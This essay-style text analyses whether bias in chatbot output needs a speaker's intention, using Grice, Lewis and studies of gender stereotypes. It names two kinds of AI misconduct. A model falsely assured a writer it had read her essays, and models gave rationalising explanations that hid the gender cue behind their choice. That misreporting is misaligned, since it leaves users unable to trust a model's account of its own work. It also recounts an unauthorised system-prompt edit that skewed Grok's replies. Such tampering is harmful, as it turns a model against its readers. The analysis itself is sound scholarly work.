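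A speaker can mean something without consciously planning to. Grice thinks we presume that people mean what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise. What a speaker means also doesn't include everything they hope to achieve by saying it. If someone passes on a fact about a colleague to get the colleague dismissed, they mean the fact and only hope for the dismissal.

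### Where somebody did mean it

In the hiring example, a user has a chatbot write "She joined in the year the board relaxed its hiring criteria" so that readers will conclude that the firm lowered its standards to hire a woman. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) discuss a similar sentence, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". They write that most listeners will infer that the speaker thinks women candidates are less qualified, although the speaker doesn't say so.

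The hiring copy meets all three conditions. The user wants readers to form a belief, and readers form it by asking why a writer would put these two facts together. If they took the sentence as just a record of dates, they would conclude nothing about the woman. So the belief depends on their recognising that somebody, in this case the user, wants them to make the connection. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton makes the same point about requests to draft an email, where the communicative intentions are plainly present but need not be inside the model.

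The account also explains why the same sentence could be harmless in a company history that lists events year by year, and how someone who insinuates something can deny having meant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that speakers can cancel what they imply by adding that they "do not mean to imply" it. If challenged, the user can say that the sentence only gives a date.

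A more careful user might want readers to reach the conclusion without noticing that anyone had led them to it. As in the handkerchief case, this user would have an aim but no speaker meaning in Grice's sense. It would be odd if hiding the intention made the copy less biased, so the account is better if it covers what people aim at as well as what they mean.

Even so, people sometimes judge words offensive without thinking that anyone meant offence. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers label 44,671 social media posts, three workers to a post, saying separately whether each post was offensive and whether its author seemed to intend offence. The two answers mostly matched, since many of the posts came from hate sites and forums for offensive jokes. But one post, whose author complained of not knowing how to pronounce the names of Korean artists, was labelled "offensive" and "no intent". Workers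 agreed about intent 75% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves many posts where they disagreed about whether the author meant to offend.

People can also skew a model on purpose. Most assistants work from a system prompt, standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up theories of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, this happened because of an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the change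 had bypassed its review of prompt edits.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a similar earlier incident, in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee's unapproved edit.

If xAI's account of the May incident is right, intention explains the skew very well. Someone wrote an instruction on one topic, the replies changed accordingly, and the company reversed the change. But the case fits Grice's conditions awkwardly. Readers took the replies to come from Grok, so they could hardly recognise the intention of an editor they had never heard of, and the edit worked without that recognition. The case therefore resembles Grice's handkerchief example more than his drawing example, and only the wider notion of an aim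 covers it.

An instruction from that July is harder to classify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The company chose those words, but they didn't specify which reports to distrust or what to put in their place, so both depended on the model. Whoever wrote the instruction may have wanted a tilt to the right, or may have wanted scepticism and got the tilt because of what the model had learned.

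### Looking for a speaker in the other cases

Nobody asked the model to say that women are worse drivers. The people most likely to have meant it are those whose writing is in the training corpus, some of whom surely wrote such things in earnest. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore the idea that models resemble photocopiers. If a page accidentally flies into a malfunctioning copier, the words on the copy still mean what they meant on the page, because they trace back to someone who wrote them. They call this derivative meaning and argue that even a new sentence from a model can have it, because training makes the model's output depend on how intelligible human text fits together.

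If a model repeats a forum post word for word, it seems fair to say that the output still expresses the poster's prejudice. But the poster was writing for the forum and had no intentions about someone using a chatbot years later. Most outputs don't copy any one author anyway. Derivative meaning may explain what the words in the remark mean, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted this reader to believe it. Authors' intentions are even less help in explaining the surgeon stories, since those authors meant only things like "Dr Hale will operate on Tuesday."

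The user who asked for a story about an operation left the surgeon's gender open. Publishing the story under their own name might make them responsible for its sentences, but a story about a male surgeon doesn't tell anyone that surgeons are men. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that a user's intentions give a model's text its meaning. They imagine a process that feeds a model random prompts, one of which happens to be a sensible request. The reply would seem just as meaningful as if a person had made the request. They find it more promising to explain meaning through readers, who can understand a text whoever produced it. But this doesn't show that anybody meant the bias, because a reader who concludes from the story that surgeons are men has drawn a conclusion that nobody put to them.

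The remaining possible speaker is the developer, with the machine acting as a proxy. Stone and Stojnić find this plausible for older systems, and cite defences of it by Nickel (2013) and by Green and Michel (2022). Nobody types the sentences in a bank's form letter or on a station departures board for the occasion, but engineers decided in advance which sentence should appear under which conditions. They don't need to have met the audience, just as the people who put up a billboard reading "Jesus loves you" can address every passing motorist without knowing any of them.

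Grice discusses the similar case of a traffic light turning red. The change means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be unnatural to say that the local authority meant this by that particular change. Grice still sees "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions", presumably because somebody adopted the rule that connects red lights with stopping.

Chatbots have no such rule for most of what they write. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot generally has no set of data that its sentences must express, and no designer has decided what it should say or in which words. A developer may want the assistant to write good stories and have no view about this surgeon.

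One could reply that a general intention is enough. Lederman and Mahowald consider a thermometer so precise that it shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. The reading still stands for that temperature, because the maker intended all its readings to stand for temperatures. Perhaps a developer likewise intends every sentence from a chatbot to have its ordinary meaning. They object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be strange if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.

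If a developer meant everything the model wrote, they would mean both of the contradictory answers that two users get to the same question. They would also mean the remark about drivers in the same sense as a recipe for soup, so an account of bias could not distinguish an edit like the one at xAI from an accident. Proxy speech is a good description when somebody has decided what a machine will say and when. The Grok edit comes close to this, unlike the model's choice of pronoun for the surgeon.

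### Whether the model means anything

Stone and Stojnić think the model itself probably lacks the intentions needed to mean the remark about drivers. On Grice's account, a speaker intends to convey a particular thought, but preference training rewards texts, and may reward certain words whatever they convey. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A model trained to please might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The "yes" in the second answer makes no sense as agreement, but it would make sense if raters tended to like answers that began with "yes".

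An intention is also a kind of commitment. Someone who has decided to explain a point stops considering whether to change the subject. Stone and Stojnić see no clear counterpart to this in a system trained to pick high-scoring text. Grice's speaker also aims to influence the beliefs of a particular audience, whereas the training reward sums up what many paid raters preferred. Stone and Stojnić think adding a system prompt or step-by-step reasoning doesn't change this, because the same reward still guides the choice of words.

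*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a similar doubt, on the grounds that intentions are fairly stable over time and fit in with a speaker's other intentions and beliefs, while a model may manage such coordination only briefly, within one session. In the surgeon stories, if a model makes the surgeon a man nine times in ten, two stories written for the same request will give the surgeon different genders 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a random number determines which stories those are. This variation is hard to reconcile with a settled intention to present surgeons as men.

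The argument from rewards is less conclusive than it looks, because what a system was rewarded for in training doesn't settle what it does afterwards. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people still intend to tell each other things. There is also evidence that models register what a user wants. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the internal states of six models showed whether the sender of a message wanted recognition or an evaluation, although three of the six didn't act on this by default. Recognising an intention is different from having one, but to mean something in Grice's sense, a speaker needs some grasp of what goes on in the audience's mind.

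Grice's conditions may also be too strict. Leighton's example is a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". The child communicates well, but probably has no intentions about what the adult will recognise. If a simpler aim is enough for the child, it might be enough for a model. Leighton also warns that even if models lack communicative intentions, it does not follow that they lack intentions of any kind, which is a much larger claim.

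Philosophers who are friendlier to the models defend claims of very different strength. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the strongest, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what they say anyone can observe, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as what the capital of France is. They then reason that answering is a speech act, speech acts are actions, and whatever performs actions has intentions. They consider these inferences reasonable but stay neutral on whether the steps are necessary truths. To critics who say that a chatbot is just autocomplete, they reply that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, yet still valuable.

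The argument depends almost entirely on the first observation. People also say that a departures board tells them when the train leaves, without inferring that the board has intentions. Cappelen and Dever argue at length that talk of ChatGPT answering questions is not loose talk of this kind. But a critic who takes "answers" as loosely as "tells" can agree that ChatGPT answers questions and still deny that it performs actions. Stone and Stojnić add that the book doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

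Lederman and Mahowald make a more cautious case. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody had called him that before. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him.

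According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have established the view itself. Stone and Stojnić object that a friend playing the same game might have been thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and got the history wrong. The description would still be about Robespierre, so the fact that a name refers to someone doesn't show what the player had in mind.

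In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) make an even weaker claim. They argue that when a model writes "Peano", the word may refer to the mathematician because of its history among people who used it for him. They leave open whether the model itself refers to anyone, or has even a minimal intention to use words as others do. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a model never means anything by a sentence.

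Other philosophers think the answer depends on how people can treat a speaker. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Butlin and Viebahn's view that only those whom others can sanction can make assertions. People can stop relying on a chatbot that gets things wrong, but that is no more a sanction than ceasing to rely on a faulty thermometer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that such arguments may matter less than they seem to, because even if we call a model's statements "quasi-assertions", people might still learn from them much as they learn from an airport announcement, whether an employee or a computer makes it.

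### Asking the model what it meant

When people are unsure what someone meant, they can ask. Grice observes that the speaker doesn't always answer from memory. A philosopher asked to explain an obscure passage in their own work may be deciding on the spot how to interpret it. A model's answer about what its output meant is even less reliable.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models of that year sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The pronoun could refer to either person, but the models' answers noted this only 5% of the time. Otherwise, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". When the researchers added names that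 indicated gender, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the name at least 97% of the time, whatever the occupations.

The researchers then asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, and sorted the explanations they received. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" has to finish the grading before going home. The model picked the professor and explained that "he" refers to the closest noun. When the sentence had "she" instead, it picked the teaching assistant and gave the same explanation, even though "professor" is closer to the pronoun in both versions. Only the pronoun had changed, so its gender must have made the difference, not the rule about the closest noun. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations openly relied on gender, for instance by calling the nurse the only female person in the sentence.

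Kotek and colleagues call such explanations rationalisations. Their four models are long out of date, and a current one may well identify the ambiguity immediately. Their warning about explanations has dated less, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. People invent reasons for their choices too, so the experiment doesn't show that models have no intentions. But a model's denial that it meant anything by making the surgeon a man is no better as evidence than an admission would be.

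### How intent-based accounts fail

The four cases and what happens in training show that intent-based accounts fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. A prejudiced person might mean the remark about drivers, but in this case nobody did. Unless the model counts as a speaker, intent-based accounts imply that the remark is unbiased, and few people who received it would agree.

The million surgeon stories are different. The people who wrote the corpus, the developers and the users all had intentions, but none of those intentions was about the ratio. Learning more about what each person had in mind would only confirm this.

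In other cases, people try to counter the skew. In the study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, training models to give respectful answers about Black people did not remove the models' associations with dialect. An account of bias based on intentions would still have to count the developers' effort in the models' favour.

Finally, people's decisions can create a skew that none of them intended. Post-training moved Olmo 3's stories towards women, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it. Unlike the people who wrote the corpus, those responsible for post-training were deliberately changing how the model behaves, but they were trying to change other aspects of its behaviour.

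Suppose that Cappelen and Dever are right and models do have intentions. That would deal with the remark about drivers, which would now have a speaker who meant it. It would do little for the surgeons. In a single story, the model would intend to write about a man, which is no more prejudiced than when a novelist does so. Over a million stories it would have a million such intentions, formed in separate conversations and each concerned with one surgeon. The model would become one more innocent author. (If one user asked for ten stories at once, a model with intentions could decide how many of the surgeons should be men, and then the ratio might be something it meant.)

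Even if a model has intentions, it need not intend a skew that survives attempts to remove it. It could intend to be even-handed and still write "he" nine times in ten, just as a person can sincerely mean to treat everyone alike and fail. And if post-training can shift a model's habits in a way its developers didn't intend, the model need not have intended the shift either.

On the version of interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald describe, attributing an attitude has to give a simpler explanation that also predicts well in other circumstances. This is why nobody explains a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground. An intention may pass that test for Marion Starlight. But the model's frequent use of "he" for surgeons doesn't justify attributing to it a wish that surgeons be men, because a learned probability of 0.9 already predicts how often it writes "he" and roughly how that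 will change with the temperature, while the wish predicts neither.

The defender could instead appeal to what people knew or should have found out. That may well be the right basis for blame, but it gives up the idea that bias is something somebody meant. For example, a developer who measures the ratio and releases the model anyway has knowingly allowed the skew but hasn't told anyone that surgeons are men.

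## Conventional meaning: bias as something the words say

A user who asks for a soup recipe and gets the remark that women are worse drivers can object without finding out who meant it, because anyone who knows English knows what the remark means. On the second of the three accounts, that meaning makes the output biased. This account works only if a sentence can keep its meaning when nobody has used it to say anything, which some philosophers deny.

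### How a convention gives a sentence its meaning

The best-known account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) starts with problems of coordination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road don't care whether they keep left or right, as long as both do the same. Once everyone in a country keeps left, each driver has a reason to keep left too. Roughly, Lewis counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention when:

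1. the members conform to it;
2. they expect one another to conform;
3. they prefer to conform as long as the others do; and
4. another regularity would have served them too, if everyone had followed that one instead.

All this must also be common knowledge in the group, but nobody has to have proposed the rule or agreed to it.

Lewis applied the idea to language by treating a language as a pairing of sentences with meanings. Countless pairings are possible, including one just like English except that "surgeon" means plumber. A community speaks English rather than another of these languages because it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in English. Its members try to say only sentences that are true in English, and they believe what others say because they expect them to do the same.

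The account involves expectations and preferences, but they belong to the community. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, borrows the philosopher Emma Borg's point that although people may need intentions to set up a convention, it doesn't follow that everyone needs an intention each time they use a word. If a sleeping passenger mutters "the bridge is closed", it is natural to think the words still mean that the bridge is closed.

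Unlike the passenger, who belongs to the community when awake, a language model never belongs to it. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots don't take part in linguistic conventions in Lewis's sense, because that would require them to coordinate with others intentionally. But they think chatbots' outputs can have conventional meaning because people have designed chatbots to act in accordance with the conventions. A chess program doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess either, but we can still treat its outputs as moves.

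### The doctor who says the wrong thing

Stone and Stojnić begin with three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbots' text is meaningful, that text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever reject the third claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and they support their position with evidence about people.

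In one example, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. The doctor believes Mary is in Room 9, but she has swapped rooms with Jane. The doctor's watch says four, but it stopped an hour ago, so it is now five. Dr X points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor meant something else. If words meant only what their speaker intended, Dr X would not have told the nurse to give Jane the medication at seven.

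Slips of the tongue take the argument further. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, even though they never intended to use the word "rats". For Stone and Stojnić, it is that word because of how it was produced. The speaker drew it from their mental vocabulary, and its history runs back through other speakers to whoever coined it.

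They argue that a model's words have histories of this kind too. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began as an imitation of the sound. In training, a model learns to treat them differently because one appears near "tennis" and "serve" and the other near "din" and "banging". When it later produces either word, its choice depends on how people used that word. Letters that a wave happens to leave in the sand have no such connection with anyone's use of a word.

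Suppose a driving instructor means to say "teenagers are worse drivers" but says "women" instead of "teenagers" by mistake. The instructor has expressed no prejudice, but the sentence is still about women, and a student could reasonably ask for a correction. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the model's remark is likewise a sexist sentence, even though no sexist speaker produced it.

They call meaning a low bar and stress that saying an output has meaning is not praise. In 2025 ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", when it hadn't retrieved them. Calling that assurance false assumes that it means something, and so does calling an output sexist because of its content.

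The most contested part of the theory concerns words whose reference changes with context. Many philosophers hold that the speaker's intention determines whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If they were simply looking for the likeliest intention, they should settle on Thatcher, the sensible reading. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language determine the referent, even when the result is absurd. One example can't establish this for every pronoun, but the remark about drivers doesn't depend on this claim because it contains no pronoun.

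### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conventions fix what words can mean, but deny that conventions alone can give a particular piece of text a meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and would naturally take her sentence to be true, yet what Sita said seems false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about.

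They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something must make a particular string English, and they think the speaker's attitudes do this. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". She need not think consciously about grammar.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable. The program that prepares text for a model splits the text into pieces according to how often letters occur together, without regard to meaning, and gives "bat" the same code in both senses. Training rewards only prediction. They also imagine a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same text, so it can't be responding to meaning.

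Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning with an example adapted from Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand leaves a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. A passer-by will understand it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, but will admit when pressed that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the passer-by supplies "ersatz meaning", and think readers also supply it when they read chatbot output.

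On this view, a chatbot that outputs "women are worse drivers" has made no statement, so it has not made a sexist one. "Driver" can also mean a golf club or a piece of software, and "worse" doesn't specify worse than whom, so without an intention behind the words, nothing determines what they are about. Readers will still take them as an insult to women. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain knowledge by reading ersatz meaning into a text, they should presumably allow that people can pick up prejudices the same way. Their view therefore still lets people object to the output for its effect on readers, rather than for what it says.

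*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, made a similar view famous. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, the paper calls the meaning people find in a model's text "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". On this view too, a critic should say only that readers will find the remark about drivers sexist.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Bender and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from the lack of communicative intent. Without that intent there is no speaker meaning, but the words may still have their linguistic meaning. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with a feel for its grammar but without knowing that it means a dog is barking. If a dog were barking, Green would still have said something true. The philosopher J. L. Austin called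 an utterance like this a phatic act. Green argues that models perform phatic acts because their output is sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore keep their standard meanings. This inference is unlikely to persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who would ask what makes the output Swahili and not some other possible language with the same grammar.

The two sides' examples are not equally strong. Stone and Stojnić can explain Sita's mistake without appealing to her intention, because her mental vocabulary supplied the word for the animal. It is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain how the nurse followed an instruction the doctor never intended to give. Their point about the shared code for "bat" applies only to a model's input, since current models then compute different numbers for the same word in different sentences. The imaginary language shows that a model's weights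 alone don't determine what its words mean, but anyone who locates meaning in a community's conventions already believes that. The same output would mean something different in the imagined case because the people who wrote the training text use the words differently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger case with sentences such as "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", where either Frank or the boy could have the briefcase. If a model writes this sentence and nothing in the model or the surrounding text favours either reading, perhaps there is no fact about which one is right. That would make some outputs indeterminate, a much weaker conclusion than that all outputs are meaningless.

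### Borrowing a language that already exists

Grindrod defends a position between those who think language models have minds and those who call them parrots. Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model mental states about the world, but thinks the model's words can still be meaningful because speakers rely on a language that other people have already made meaningful. Grindrod uses two older theories to show how this could work.

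The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers from consumers of a naming practice. Aristotle's contemporaries could meet Aristotle and add to what people knew about him. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name, relying on information that others passed down, but we still refer to Aristotle when we use it. Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name and never a producer. (Evans himself thought that a speaker must intend to join a particular practice, a condition that Grindrod drops.)

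Ruth Millikan's theory relies even less on the speaker's mind. In it, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of a statement, for example, is to give hearers beliefs. A particular statement keeps this function even if nobody believes it, much as a heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. The function depends on why someone or something reproduced the words. A model writes a sentence because of how people have used those words, whereas the ant's trail resembles one by coincidence.

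If the position extends from names to general words such as "women", as Grindrod intends, the remark about drivers is a meaningful and sexist sentence. The model has never seen anyone drive, so the remark is not a fresh observation and adds no evidence about drivers beyond what was in the corpus. Grindrod admits that ambiguity and words such as "that" need more work, and suggests that communicative intentions may be one of several routes to meaning.

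### Slurs and generalisations

Slurs fit the conventional account best. A slur insults a group even in a question or a denial, such as a statement that a neighbour is *not* one. Philosophers disagree about whether the contempt is part of the word's meaning or comes from a community's ban on using it. On either view, the offence depends on a shared practice, so a slur produced by a model is still a slur, whatever goes on inside the model. Reclaimed slurs are an exception because it matters who is speaking. As Resnik notes, language that is off-limits in public may be acceptable among members of a marginalised group, and a chatbot belongs to no such group.

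"Women are worse drivers" contains no insulting word, so any objection must be to what the whole sentence means. That meaning is hard to state because the sentence is a generic. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, compare "insects have six legs", which holds for almost all insects, with "mosquitoes carry malaria", which holds for fewer than 1% of mosquitoes. People accept both. Sarah-Jane Leslie proposes that generics express a basic habit of generalising from what seems characteristic or striking about a kind. Rachel Sterken argues that they express different generalisations in different contexts. If so, a remark that turns up in a soup recipe has little context to fix its meaning.

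This looseness helps protect a prejudice. One excellent woman driver refutes "all women are worse drivers than all men" but not the generic, and anyone challenged can reply that they never said "all". Listeners may still hear something close to "all". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people overestimate how common a property is when it is striking or dangerous.

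To see whether language models have picked up a similar tendency, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested which of "all", "most" and "some" fits a generic best. For "tigers have stripes", they measured the surprisal of "stripes" (the same quantity as the training loss on a single word) after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". The quantifier that gave the lowest surprisal counted as the best fit. When a property took several words, they averaged the surprisal over those words. For ordinary generics, "all" and "most" each fit best about 40% of the time, and "some" a little under 20%.

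They then tested 504 stereotypes on the base version of Mistral 7B and an instruction-tuned version. The best fit was usually "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. When they changed wording like "Catalans are" to "people who are Catalan are", "some" became the most frequent best fit for negative stereotypes about real groups. With the tuned model, "all" was also the best fit less often for real groups, and "some" more often. But for negative claims about invented groups, such as "craguils are murderers", the tuned model's best fit was still often "all", even with the "people who are" wording.

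No model can have learned a stereotype about craguils, so that result must come from the other words in the sentence. People who accuse a whole group may tend to write "all", which would make "murderers" easier to predict after it. The test therefore measures how well words go together, not what a model would assert if asked, and it didn't examine generated text. The difference between real and invented groups still suggests that tuning adjusted what the model does with groups that people had thought to protect, and did less to the general pattern. Later work is consistent with this. In the 2026 study by Kazemi and colleagues, models that answered accurately about who does which work still wrote mostly male characters in media scripts.

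"Women are worse drivers" ranks women below another group, presumably men, no matter how many women the generic is taken to cover. A critic can identify this ranking from the sentence's conventional meaning, but still has to say what is wrong with it, for instance that it is false or that it demeans people by lumping them together.

### Masculine forms used for everyone

An older convention let "he" and words such as "congressman" cover everyone, so under it "A surgeon must wash his hands" applies to women too. But by Lewis's definition, the convention lasts only while people expect one another to follow it. If half of a sentence's readers take "his" to include women and half don't, no single convention settles its meaning, and it may include women in one group's usage but not in the other's.

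Mistakes can also change conventions. Green's example is "beg the question", which used to mean only assuming what one is supposed to prove. So many people used it for "raise the question" that it now has both meanings. Reformers who promote "congressperson" and the singular "they" are trying to change conventions deliberately.

Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, examined how nine models handle these two reforms. For each of 52 sets of job words, they compared how likely each model was to complete a sentence such as "Casey is a…" with "congressperson", "congresswoman" or "congressman", though they could test only 12 sets on the three GPT models. They did the same with "they", "she" and "he" in 40 other sentences. Because the sentences were about named individuals, the study bears more directly on which forms models prefer for a particular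 person than on whether "he" can cover everyone.

The researchers told the models to use language with a positive quality, such as "correct" or "natural" language, and compared the results with those for other instructions. When the other instructions were to sound conservative or progressive, the "correct" and "natural" pronouns were closer to the conservative ones, while the results for job words were mixed. When the other instructions named political values, such as being inclusive or following tradition, the results were closer to the conservative side in almost every case.

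Watson and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias in what models treat as good English. Part of it comes from the comparison, because asking for inclusive language is close to asking for the reformed words, and asking for natural language could hardly produce as many of them. A model asked for natural English may also just favour common usage, and "they" for a named individual was uncommon in most training text. Even so, a chatbot that corrects "they" to "he" and calls the change a matter of grammar takes a side in a dispute about convention while appearing neutral.

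The study's other experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to word choice. The GPT and Llama models mostly used more reformed language when the prompt drew attention to it, while the other three models showed no clear pattern. Assuming the regressions use the usual logistic scale, the results for Llama 3.1 imply that the probability of "they" was about 4% in a plain sentence, 7% after an instruction to use gender-inclusive language, and 80% after a note that the person uses "they". The same instruction raised the probability of a neutral job word from about 28% to 42%. A model may therefore write "congressman" unprompted even if it recommends "congressperson" when asked.

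These models are old, but newer ones are sensitive to context in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2026 that one irrelevant sentence about a customer could change the pronoun a model chose for a mechanic.

### "The surgeon said he was late"

Suppose a story contains the sentence "The surgeon said he was late." If "he" refers to the surgeon, then by the conventions of English the sentence means that this surgeon is male. It implies nothing about other surgeons, and saying that one man was late is not objectionable. A million such sentences still imply nothing about surgeons in general, and because the stories are fiction, they don't describe any real surgeon either. An account that judges each sentence by its meaning and adds up the results therefore finds no bias.

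A sentence might still presuppose that most surgeons are men, even if it doesn't state it. A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. "The surgeon has stopped smoking" presupposes that the surgeon used to smoke, and so do the denial, "The surgeon hasn't stopped smoking", and the question, "Has the surgeon stopped smoking?" Similarly, "he" still presupposes that the surgeon is male in the question "Did the surgeon say he was late?" But it presupposes this only about that surgeon, and leaves open whether most surgeons are men.

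Other sentences do presuppose something general. "Even a woman could perform this operation" assumes that women are less likely than others to manage it. "She's a surgeon, but a good one" draws a contrast that makes sense only if one expects a woman, or perhaps a surgeon, to be bad at the job. The conventional account can therefore cover more than open statements, since a critic can point to "even" and "but". Whether that helps with chatbots depends on what presupposition is. For the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a speaker presupposes something by acting as if it were common ground, which a model may be unable to do. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of the language govern presupposition, so chatbot text could have it too. The story about the surgeon doesn't presuppose anything about surgeons in general on either view.

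An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it, and listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Readers of the hiring copy wonder why anyone would mention a woman's arrival and the relaxed criteria together. "He" in the surgeon story raises no such question, because a writer referring back to the surgeon in English has to pick a pronoun or reword the sentence to avoid one. Trying to cancel the implicature confirms this difference. A writer could withdraw what the hiring copy suggests, but adding "I don't mean to imply that surgeons are men" after the sentence about lateness would only puzzle the reader.

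A collection can suggest something that no sentence in it does. If a novelist published a hundred stories about surgeons, all of them men, a critic could fairly ask what the novelist meant by that, because one person made all hundred choices and expected readers to see them together. The million stories have no such author and, if each goes to a different user, no such reader. Treating the developer or the model as the author would make the bias depend on what somebody meant, which would bring back the problems of intent-based accounts. People who read many of the stories may well come to expect surgeons to be men, but they would learn this from how often the surgeons are men, as they might by watching who comes out of an operating theatre, and not from what the sentences mean.

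### Separating a word's meaning from its associations

Resnik proposes that models represent a word's conventional meaning, which stays stable over long periods, separately from what the word conveys in a particular context. The conventional meanings of "nurse" and "surgeon" don't include gender. Resnik offers this as a starting point, not a finished design, and doesn't want to go back to writing definitions by hand.

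Researchers already use the distinction to measure bias. Resnik cites 2022 work by Card and colleagues on words for immigrant groups, such as "Mexican". The conventional meaning of these words includes being human, so the researchers could detect dehumanising language by looking for contexts that associated the groups with vermin or disease.

The proposal fits best where a model has to interpret someone else's writing. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", the conventional meanings of "doctor" and "nurse" don't indicate who was late. A model that relied only on those meanings would call the sentence ambiguous, but the models that Kotek and colleagues tested seldom did.

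For other purposes, the line between standing meaning and other associations is less helpful. In Resnik's example, the nurses' blue work clothes and their formal dresses both lie outside the meaning of "nurse", yet Resnik objects only to relying on the dresses. A model that ignored everything outside standing meaning would lose most of its useful knowledge, but using all of it would keep the prejudice. Developers would still have to separate acceptable associations from unacceptable ones by some other means. Slurs cause the opposite problem, because if contempt is part of a slur's standing meaning, it falls on the side of the line that Resnik regards as mostly safe.

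Stories present a further difficulty. Even if the model represents "surgeon" with no trace of gender, it must still continue "The surgeon said" with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun, and any probability of "he" is consistent with what "surgeon" means. A developer could keep the 70% from the corpus, match the share of men in the profession or aim for an even split, but the meaning of the word gives no reason to prefer any of these.

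## Structural significance: bias as what a pattern does in society

On the third account, a recurring pattern is biased when it helps keep a group at a disadvantage in a given social arrangement. A developer might therefore decide how many fictional surgeons should be men by considering the consequences of the choice, since the meaning of "surgeon" doesn't determine the number.

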